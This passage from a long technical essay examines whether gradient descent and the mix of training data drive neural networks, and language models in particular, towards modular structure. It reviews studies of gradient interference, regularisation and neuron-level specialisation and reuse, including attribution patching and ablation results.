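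Applied to text, this supports the earlier argument about receipts and recipes, since recipes supply the combination that receipts lack. The theory would then favour separate units even if division and prices still occurred together most of the time. Rarity limits the effect here too. The basic theory assumes that the network reproduces its inputs perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues instead allowed some error in exchange for lower energy use, the network ignored very rare combinations.

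The theory's assumptions also fit language models only in part. It assumes that activity is nonnegative and penalized, constraints that Dorrell and colleagues compare to ReLU units and weight decay. But the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers can contain negative numbers, and ordinary pretraining puts no direct penalty on activity. When Dorrell and colleagues removed both constraints from a network that had to report two properties of an image, it did not develop separate units for the two properties. Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks, whose units can be negative, shared computations across tasks but did not have separate units for each computation.

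## Whether gradient descent favours the modular solution

Modular networks can be a tiny fraction of the networks that do a task perfectly. For example, a two-layer linear network can pass its inputs through unchanged with any invertible matrix as its first layer, provided the second layer is the inverse of the first. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues point out in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) that only a vanishingly small share of these pairs keep each input in its own channel. A search that treats all correct solutions alike will therefore practically never end at a modular one.

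Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, show in a simplified model that an ordinary network needs exponentially more training examples as a task gains independent dimensions, while a network whose modules match the task does not. But they also designed a special learning rule, because modules built into a network often fail to line up with the parts of the task. Even if modules would be useful in the finished network, they will form only if something acts through the gradients during training to produce them.

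### Fast re-adaptation

In simulated evolution, circuits that adapted quickly after the goal switched left more copies than their rivals, but a language model in training has no rivals. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, the post's writer suggests that varying the goal selects for adaptability because the model constantly has to adjust to related goals. The comment does not explain how this selection would happen with only one network.

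A short calculation, which does not come from that post, gives one candidate. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. Their dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results, so it is positive when a step that helps one task also helps the other. Take one step of size $\eta$ on A and then one on B. The second gradient applies at a slightly different point from the first, which adds a small correction to the total change. Averaged over the two possible orders, the change in the weights is

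$$\Delta w\approx-\eta\,(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B).$$

The last term moves the weights towards places where the two gradients agree, so that the network can improve on both tasks at once. Alternating tasks therefore weakly favours weights that adapt easily, even without competition. A single step on both tasks lacks this term, and nearly every pretraining step already contains all the common tasks.

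Two experiments used gradient descent to train networks on switching goals. One comes from an online comment by a reader of the AI Safety Camp team's proposals. The network received an image of two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. In the fixed condition it had to output their sum, $x+y$. In the varying condition it had to output $ax+by$, where $a$ and $b$ were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. Both conditions lasted 100 passes, and the varying one ended with ten passes on the plain sum.

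To measure modularity, the commenter kept one digit, replaced the other and recorded how much the network's activity changed relative to its size:

$$\frac{|v-w|}{\sqrt{|v|\,|w|}},$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the lists of activations before and after. If each digit has its own part of the network, much of the activity should stay the same. The average was 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the varying goals, over about four random seeds each. One or two further runs with varying goals failed to learn anything.

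The commenter was rightly dissatisfied with this measure. Rotating or reflecting lists of activations, as the matrix $H$ does, preserves their lengths and the distances between them. A network that spreads both digits over all its units can therefore score about the same as one that gives each digit its own units. Adding a large constant to every activation also lowers the score. The experiment suggests that varying the goal changes the network's activity, but not that it makes the network more modular.

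*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) describes a larger test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The experimenters trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to recognise aeroplanes in one pass through the data and trucks in the next. At each switch, they multiplied the filter weights by 0.99, since Kashtan and Alon had also penalised large circuits. They computed $Q$ from the connections between the network's channels, which are groups of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the image.

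| Network | $Q$ |
|---|---|
| Before training (average of ten) | 0.142 |
| Fixed goal | 0.187 |
| Fixed goal, with weight shrinkage | 0.200 |
| Switching goals, with weight shrinkage | 0.204 |

Switching and shrinkage together raised $Q$ by 0.018 over the fixed goal, and shrinkage alone raised it by 0.013. The remaining difference of about 0.005 comes from single runs, so it could easily be chance. However, $Q$ tended to rise as the number of goals increased from two to eight, and the same comparison on a second image collection gave 0.219 with switching and 0.198 without.

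The switching network also learned to recognise cats, a category it had not trained on, faster than both fixed-goal networks. For ships, switching between some pairs of goals led to slower learning than training on the fixed goal. The experimenters assumed that the categories share subtasks such as detecting edges and curves, but they did not build the goals from known subtasks. Switching produced both modules and faster adaptation in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, and these runs reproduce the faster adaptation more convincingly.

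### The argument from interference

If shuffled text rarely requires re-adaptation, the pressure towards modules must come from the number of different things a network has to do at once. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make this argument for next-token prediction on mixed text in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They found that language tasks and three kinds of reasoning task depend on largely different neurons in six language models, and they suggest that this separation keeps different computations from interfering with one another. Specialised regions may save energy in a brain, but a language model's loss does not penalise active neurons.

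Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel. Predicting a word near the end may take deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning about motives and physical reasoning about the path of a bullet, as well as the grammar of the sentence. They argue that if the network represents several kinds of information at the same time while processing text, their codes have to remain separable or they will corrupt one another. They also argue that if the neurons for different computations are intermixed, an update during learning that improves one computation will tend to disturb the others. They suggest that this pressure may be enough on its own to produce modules.

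The processing part requires only separable codes. These need separate directions in the network's activity, but two directions can run through the same units, as they did in the recurrent networks with tanh units. Networks can even represent many more features than they have units, provided that few are active at once, which further weakens the pressure towards modularity. A network that reads a detective novel therefore has to keep motives and bullet paths distinguishable, but it doesn't need a separate group of neurons for each.

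The learning part has been studied for a long time, but mostly in a different setting, where a network learns one task and then another. The network often loses the first task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Han and colleagues cite a 1989 study of this problem by McCloskey and Cohen. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a network of about eight billion parameters on prose, then Python code, then mathematics, as a baseline for a new architecture. After the Python stage, when given the opening words of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, the network continued with Python source code. Over the whole sequence, its perplexity on the earlier kinds of text rose by roughly 37%, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss.

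Shuffling is the usual remedy for this. If an update from code makes the network worse at predicting prose, the prose in the next batch produces a gradient that repairs the damage. Each of Ganguli's stages lasted hundreds of millions of tokens without such repairs. In ordinary pretraining, Han and colleagues' second argument has to rest on what happens when the program combines the gradients of several tasks in a single step.

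### Conflict within a step

Suppose that half of a batch belongs to task A and half to task B, and that both use the same weights. The step follows the average gradient:

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\,(g_A+g_B).$$

To first order, the loss on A changes by $g_A\cdot\Delta w$, so it falls by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(|g_A|^2+g_A\cdot g_B\right).$$

If A and B had separate weights, B's gradient would not change A's weights, and the loss on A would fall by $\eta|g_A|^2/2$. Sharing weights only adds a term proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, and in a shuffled batch, gradient interference is this dot product. If both gradients have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

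| Cosine | Drop in A's loss with shared weights | Drop with separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5$\eta$ |
| −0.5 | 0.25$\eta$ | 0.5$\eta$ |
| 0 | 0.5$\eta$ | 0.5$\eta$ |
| 0.5 | 0.75$\eta$ | 0.5$\eta$ |
| 1 | $\eta$ | 0.5$\eta$ |

If A and B have gradients of equal size with a cosine of −0.5, A learns half as fast with shared weights as it would with its own. At any positive cosine, A learns faster by sharing, which also takes half as many weights. Interference therefore favours separate weights only where the gradients conflict. This is more specific than a general preference for modules, and closer to what we would expect from modularly varying goals (MVG). For example, two kinds of text that both need division should have gradients that agree on the weights that divide, but may conflict on the weights that format the answer.

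Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, prove the same formula for any number of tasks with unequal shares. If task A has a share $p$ of the batch and the rest of the batch acts as a single task with a unit gradient, the loss on A with shared weights falls by $\eta(p+(1-p)\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If A makes up 1% of the text, its loss falls by only 0.01$\eta$ with separate weights. With shared weights and a cosine of 0.05, it falls by about 0.06$\eta$, six times as much. With a cosine of −0.05, it rises by about 0.04$\eta$. Sharing weights can therefore help or harm rare subtasks the most, depending on whether their gradients agree or conflict with those of common ones.

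Gradient descent does not compare the two arrangements of weights as the formula does, but it could still drift towards the better one by changing each weight separately. Suppose that task A has a slope of 1 on each of three weights, while task B has slopes of 1, −1 and 0. The average slopes are 1, 0 and ½, so the first weight, on which the tasks agree, changes fastest, the second does not change, and the third changes at half the speed of the first. Over many steps, the network would learn whatever both tasks can use, and the rest of what it learns about A would accumulate in weights that B does not affect. This is a plausible route to modules, but the slopes change as the network does, so an early separation may not last.

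Modularity can also arise without conflict between goals. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, the gradients of the two goals' errors are always at right angles, because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Apart from the effect of the small weight penalty, training on one goal neither helps nor hinders the other. Training on both still produces the modular matrix, because one matrix must solve both goals.

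The formula also implies that conflict between tasks should be most visible late in training, when the network has exhausted the improvements on which its tasks agree. At a minimum of the average loss, the weighted gradients of the tasks must sum to zero. Either each gradient is zero and the tasks no longer compete, or the gradients point in opposing directions.

Such conflict is easy to overlook when gradients are compared over a whole language model. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and for question answering while a language model trained on both by reinforcement learning. The cosine stayed close to zero over the whole model, but there was consistent conflict in some places and consistent agreement in others within individual attention modules, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP modules, which process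 each position separately. Pretraining may differ, but a cosine near zero for a whole network is compatible with strong local conflict and agreement.

Meng and colleagues turned the same quantities into a training method, which divides a network into attention heads and blocks of MLP units. If different kinds of text push a block in similar directions, the method moves the block towards a shared module. If one kind of text dominates the block's gradient, the method assigns the block mainly to that text and weakens the updates from the others. A network of 160 million parameters trained this way gave more exactly correct answers than one trained normally on all six synthetic tasks. The method should have helped little if ordinary gradient descent already sorted its weights this well. The specialised modules correspond to whole tasks, not subtasks. For example, the task LOOKUP ADD appears to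 combine two others, LOOKUP and ADD, but the method gives each of the three its own module and leaves any common computation to the shared one.

### When the same function appears twice

The step formula implies that two tasks will share weights only if their gradients already act on the same weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested what happens when they do not. They trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ from four two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two additions are the same function on the same range of numbers, but each had its own input and output units.

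Csordás and colleagues found that networks trained to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ had learned addition twice. After training, they froze the weights and searched for the smallest set that could still compute each sum, by learning which weights to keep and which to delete. The two sets barely overlapped. When they deleted every weight needed for $a+b$, a recurrent network still got $c+d$ right 100% of the time, but $a+b$ only 2% of the time. For a simple feedforward network, the figures were 94% and 20%.

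In a second task, the networks had to add or multiply two numbers, with a cue indicating which, and both operations used the same input and output units. The operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. The networks showed functional specialization but did not reuse components.

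Simultaneous demands, which led to separate representations in the work of Ravi and colleagues, do not explain this result, because sharing was also low when Csordás and colleagues presented the pairs one after the other. Transformers make sharing easier by applying the same weights at every position in the text, so two sums in different sentences can pass through the same adder without special routing. But a sum whose inputs only become available in a later layer cannot use an adder in an earlier layer, which has already run.

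When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks to translate short commands into sequences of actions, they also found that some weights served only certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed all of them. Recombination should encourage the opposite, but the training data deliberately left out some combinations, so it probably recombined parts of commands less than ordinary text recombines its parts.

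Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, proved a related result for linear networks. In a simple example, there are eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and a unique index for each object, and it must produce one output that depends only on the features and another that is unique to the object. The features and the index predict the first output equally well on the training data, but only the features allow the network to generalise. A network that used only the features could get the first output right for all eight objects after training on four random ones, in about 91% of cases.

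Jarvis and colleagues showed that an ordinary network trained by gradient descent from small weights never learns to use the features alone, for any dataset in the family they studied. The features and the index are correlated in the training data, and gradient descent learns them together. Giving each output its own hidden layer helped only partly. The network became fully systematic only when the designers also separated the inputs, so that no index reached the part that handled features.

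"Never" is accurate but strict, because the index's share can be very small. In the simplest case, where one index has the same strength as the features, the equations imply that the index supplies a fraction $1/(1+2^n)$ of the feature-based answer when there are $n$ features. (This result applies the paper's model but does not appear in the paper.) That is 11% for three features and about 0.1% for ten. As features recombine in more ways, each index is useful in a smaller share of the examples, and its influence shrinks. In text, a model can complete a common calculation such as 6 ÷ 2 from memory or by dividing. The linear result suggests that gradient descent will train the model to use some of both, and that more recombination will shift the balance towards dividing.

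Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits in a row. One output named each digit separately and the other named the whole number, from 0 to 999. When both outputs shared one set of layers, the network did worse at naming the separate digits in new images. When each output had its own layers, with half as many filters each, the error on the separate digits fell nearly to zero. The experimenters built in this separation, and training did not produce it in the shared network despite the interference between the two outputs.

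### Limited capacity

A large network has room for two adders, but a small one may not. Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, studied how limited resources affect specialisation in networks that already have a modular structure. They connected two recurrent networks of 25 units each and gave each an image of a different digit. The pair had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The sensible division of labour is for each network to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

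The networks seldom kept to the modular solution. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation partly by training a separate classifier to read each digit from each network's activity. Specialisation was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two modules, and rose sharply only near the maximum. In their design, a $Q$ of 0.4 means that 11% of the possible connections between the networks are present, or about 69 in each direction, far more than a single bit requires. Structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation when the remaining connections can carry this much information.

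Two conditions favoured specialisation. The digits had to vary independently, and resources had to be scarce. Specialisation disappeared as Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, much as division and price formatting would merge in a corpus of shop receipts. If each network received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on having few connections between the networks. If both received both digits, they specialised once each was too small to recognise two digits by itself.

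A model with hundreds of billions of weights may still be short of capacity, because its task is also much larger. If the skills in text follow the power law that Michaud and colleagues proposed, every model lacks some rare skills, and every common skill that it stores twice takes up space that a rare one could use. Limited capacity should therefore favour reuse even in very large models, though it also favours merging subtasks that usually occur together.

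### The form of the update

Penalising connections produced modules in evolving networks, and penalising the absolute size of weights did the same in networks that Shi and colleagues trained. Friedlander and colleagues found that how weights change can matter as much as the penalty on them. Most simulations of evolution mutate a number by adding a random amount to it, but Friedlander and colleagues argue that real mutations usually multiply the strength of an interaction, for example by halving how tightly a protein binds to DNA.

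In the first simulation, two numbers, $a$ and $b$, evolved with the sole goal of adding up to 1. With additive mutations, the population spread out along the line of correct solutions. With multiplicative mutations, it gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one number is almost zero. In the second simulation, two matrices evolved so that their product would be the identity. Both kinds of mutation led to nearly perfect solutions, but only multiplicative mutations made the matrices themselves diagonal, with a separate channel for each input. This happened even though the goal never changed and there was no penalty for connections.

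Multiplicative mutations can favour modular solutions because they change a number in proportion to its size. A number close to zero hardly moves, so zeros accumulate, and when the goal is modular, the solutions with the most zeros are modular too. Additive mutations move a small number as easily as a large one and soon disturb any zero. Friedlander and colleagues noted that multiplicative mutations did not produce modules when selection was too strict, because the population could not escape from non-modular solutions. They also noted that additive mutations could produce sparse solutions if the numbers were not allowed to become negative.

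Gradient descent adds. The change in a weight is $-\eta$ times the slope, and the slope does not shrink just because the weight is small. By analogy, gradient descent should not produce modules from a modular goal unless something else helps it. The analogy has limits, since gradient steps are not random, and in a deep network their combined effect is partly multiplicative. Suppose that a signal passes through two equal weights in a row, so that its strength is $m=w^2$. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the other weight, and one step changes the strength of the whole path by about

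$$\Delta m\approx-2\eta\,m\,\frac{dL}{dm}.$$

Under gradient descent, strong paths grow faster than weak ones, as they do under multiplicative mutation. This biases training somewhat towards using few paths. In the linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues, however, the same effect strengthened the main directions in the data rather than individual units, and those directions combined the features with the index. Most developers use optimisers that rescale each weight's update, which probably also weakens the effect, because a small slope no longer means a small step.

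Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that noise that grows with a unit's activity can lead training to a modular solution. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different random function of a single input. A modular network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training produced mixed connections. They then added random noise to each unit's activity $h$, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. The connections stayed mixed when $\alpha$ was 0, which gave every unit equally strong noise, but four channels appeared when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, which made more active units noisier.

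The mathematics is short for a network with one hidden layer. Noise in a unit reaches the output through the unit's outgoing weights, so it adds to the expected squared error an amount

$$\sigma^2\sum W^2\,|h|^{\alpha},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and the sum covers all outgoing weights $W$. If $\alpha=0$, only the squared weights remain, and the noise acts exactly like weight decay. As in the example with the matrix $H$, that does not favour separate channels. If $\alpha$ is positive, the cost also depends on how active each unit is, and mixing can become expensive. Adding a penalty of this form directly to the loss, without any noise, also produced modules. It worked much better with ReLU units than with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off.

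Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has a similar effect because it removes more signal from more active units. Qian and colleagues found that randomly switching off 5% of units was enough to promote modules. However, many developers of large language models don't use dropout in pretraining, and the weight decay they do use corresponds to the case that produced no modules.

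Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, because the network has to learn from examples that changing one input leaves the other outputs unaffected. A language model would need far too much data if it had to separate thousands of subtasks that were all active at once. But a single prediction in text probably involves only a few, so the data required may depend more on the number of subtasks per prediction than on the number in the whole corpus.

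## Measuring modules in trained language models

In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, networks learned addition twice, with separate weights for each sum. A search for specialised parts would find them in these networks, but a test for reuse would fail because the two sums did not share an adder. Anyone looking for the effect of modularly varying goals (MVG) in a language model therefore has to decide which kind of structure would count.

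Kashtan and Alon measured structural modularity, which is hard to apply to a transformer because each component adds its output to a running total that every later component can take as input. Nearly every component is therefore connected to all later ones, though how much one relies on another varies. Clusters of components that rely heavily on each other would also be weak evidence about the training data, since a penalty on connections can produce them by itself.

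Functional specialization is easier to measure. A researcher finds the units that matter for arithmetic and those that matter for grammar, then checks whether they differ. However, a network with a separate circuit for each kind of text would pass this check without reusing any of them.

The evolved circuits reused components, keeping their XOR gates when the goal changed from AND to OR. The equivalent in a language model would be a group of neurons that performs division for both receipts and recipes. To show this, a researcher needs two tasks that share a subtask but differ otherwise, evidence that both tasks depend on the same neurons, and some sign that those neurons do the same job in each.

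| Network that handles both G1 and G2 | Clusters in the wiring | Different units for each goal | Same part serves both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete circuit for each goal, plus a switch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared XORs and an adjustable final group | Yes | Few or none | Yes |
| One tangled circuit | No | Perhaps | No separable part to share |

### Scoring neurons with a pair of sentences

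Most of the evidence comes from minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. Han and colleagues explain their method, attribution patching, with "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the choice of verb.

The researcher first runs the model on the plural sentence and records the activation of every neuron at the last word, then does the same with the singular sentence. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The quantity of interest is the gap between the logits of "are" and "is" on the plural sentence. A backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, then gives the slope of this gap for each neuron, meaning how much the gap would grow if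 that neuron's activation rose slightly. The neuron's score is

$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{plural}}-z_i^{\text{singular}}\right)\times\text{slope}_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$.

If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the plural sentence and 0.5 on the singular one, with a slope of 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Setting its activation to 0.5 during the plural run should therefore shrink the gap by about 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb, or if it strongly promotes "are" but has the same activation on both sentences. The subtraction removes whatever the two sentences have in common, such as knowledge about tables. The researcher adds up each neuron's scores over hundreds of sentence pairs and keeps the neurons with the highest totals.

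Attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward run per pair of inputs. An exact test would replace one neuron at a time and rerun the model, and the models that Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each. However, attribution patching treats the slope as constant. If the gap stops changing once the neuron's activation passes 1, the slope at 2.0 is zero, and the method misses the effect of a drop to 0.5. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, say the simple version is often inaccurate and use one that measures the slope at several points between the two inputs.

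Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons, and only at the final position. This excludes any neuron that detects the plural at "keys", as well as the attention heads that carry this information to the final position. If a model divides to complete the jam sentence, the method could find neurons that produce the "3" but would probably miss the parts that located the 6 and the 2.

### Four domains in six models

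Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language, including agreement and the plurals of invented words. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic in digits and in words, logic, and predicting the output of short programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, for example whether charcoal absorbs or reflects light, and nine tested social reasoning, for example how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

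The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Han and colleagues used only pairs on which a model got both versions right. They dropped a task for any model that did this on fewer than 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The top 0.1% of neurons were listed for each task. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For the smallest model, whose lists had 1,311 neurons each, those averages correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons, whereas two random lists would typically share one or two. Overlap was higher within domains than between them in all six models.

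To test whether the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, replaced their activations with the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
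|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Much of the headline result comes from formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average accuracy loss would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant.

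The size of the performance drop also depends on the kind of ablation (disabling or replacing part of a network). Substituting values from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' activations with their averages lowered performance by 1.8 to 8.0 points within a domain and by 0.3 to 1.0 points across domains. The drop was still larger within domains, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons, so it depended on them much less than a circuit depends on its only XOR.

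### Longer lists, shared wording and a weaker model

The boundary between domains is sharp only among the highest-scoring neurons. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with lists of different lengths on all six models, and the ablation only on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
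|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Part of the convergence is arithmetic, since long lists from a limited pool must overlap more. But the ablation results also support convergence, since at 5% the neurons chosen for a task in one domain matter a good deal for tasks in the others. This is compatible with MVG, because a reusable part should appear on the lists of many tasks. It is also compatible with a model that has some general machinery every task needs, and the overlap figures cannot distinguish the two.

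Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar wording, which could produce overlap without any shared computation. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for grouping by sentence meaning, as judged by a separate language model, and 0.12 for grouping by word counts. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This excess was 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence meaning and 0.38 after controlling for word counts, so meaning seems to explain some of the pattern but not all of it.

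The supplement also reports the same analysis for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It handled the language tasks about as well as the large models but got both versions right on only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains, usually because it preferred the same answer to both. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those kinds from each other. This makes it unlikely that the tasks or the method alone create the four domains. The result also matters for the MVG hypothesis, since GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning, did not develop separate reasoning modules even though it too was trained by next-token prediction on varied web pages.

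### The same heads in different tasks

The best-known evidence of component reuse comes from GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at the school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should predict "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require choosing one item from the context and copying it, though the sentences have little in common.

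Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the output to trace the attention heads that affected each answer. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has appeared twice, and later "mover" heads copy a word from the context into the prediction. The step between them differs by task. In the name task, the repetition of "Robert" makes "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from that name. In the colour task, other heads use the repeated object to steer the mover heads towards its colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

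A second experiment tested whether the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and its inhibition heads were active during the task but sent a signal too noisy to help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is close to the switch from G1 to G2.

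Different tasks do not always reuse the same heads. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit in GPT-2 Small for choosing a later year than a given one shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. They picked their own two tasks because they expected similar processes, and they studied only one model, so their result shows that reuse can happen but not how common it is.

Grammatical agreement is a broader test because number agreement recurs in nearly all English text and takes several forms. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. The study selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences,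 rather than using attribution patching.

The lists of units were stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for a phenomenon in half, the lists from the two halves shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% when they shuffled the labels. Disabling the listed units reduced accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, though the effect ranged from under 1% in one model to 21% in another.

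Subject–verb agreement ("the keys are"), determiner–noun agreement ("these keys") and agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent ("Katherine helped herself") drew on overlapping units. Lists for different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement lists shared 6% to 8% with lists for other phenomena. Phenomena involving quantifiers, which grammarians also group together, shared almost no units. No unit appeared on all 67 lists, so these models do not seem to have a general grammar module.

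A control by Kryvosheieva and colleagues weakens the result. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below 15%, the lowest overlap between different types of agreement. Some of the overlap between agreement types may therefore reflect a response to any changed word. They also did not disable the units for one type of agreement and test another. Han and colleagues came close to this test, since five of their eight language tasks involve agreement, but their 20.4-point figure covers the whole language domain.

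The same subtask can also recur across languages. In Gemma, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by about 10%, and those for Chinese and English by about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. MVG would predict some reuse across languages, but the overlap between English and Russian was well below the overlap among types of agreement within English.

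Shared units may also reflect a shared answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads chosen on symbolic problems also affected answers to natural-language versions of those problems. The paper treats this as partial reuse, but notes that both versions ended in a yes or no, so the shared heads might handle the answer rather than weigh the evidence. The same doubt applies to some results of Han and colleagues. Seven of their nine physical tasks use one template, with two solved examples followed by a choice between two labels. Neurons that turn a judgement into a choice of label could appear on the lists for all seven tasks even if the model worked out floating and melting in different parts of the network.

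### When the method changes the answer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for specialised units with a test that neuroscientists use on people. They compared a model's activations on 240 sentences with its activations on 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. Disabling these units severely damaged performance on language tasks in all ten models where they tried it, while disabling random units had little effect.

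The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic problems, and for social units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and social units in four. This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who found all four domains in every model. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues used smaller models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and their social contrast used only ten stories of each kind. Either a weak method or an absence of modules would produce these mixed results.

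The two groups also disagree about what happens to reasoning when language units are disabled. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models without their language units could not do any task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that disabling language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. Hanna and colleagues give a possible reason for the difference. Transformers contain a few outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours', and searches for large differences in activation tend to pick them. Setting these neurons to zero, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, can severely damage a model regardless of what the neurons do. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar search, but their shuffled-label control would have shown if it had picked mostly outliers.

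Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is a small set of connections between components that can do a task nearly as well as the full model. To test a candidate, they let its connections carry activations from the original input and made all others carry activations from the altered one. If $m$ is the score of the full model, $m_\emptyset$ its score on the altered input and $m_C$ the score of the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is

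$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}.$$

For each of ten tasks, one study took the smallest circuit that reached 85%. Five tasks were "formal", testing grammar or word meaning, and five were "functional", such as tracking which object is in which box.

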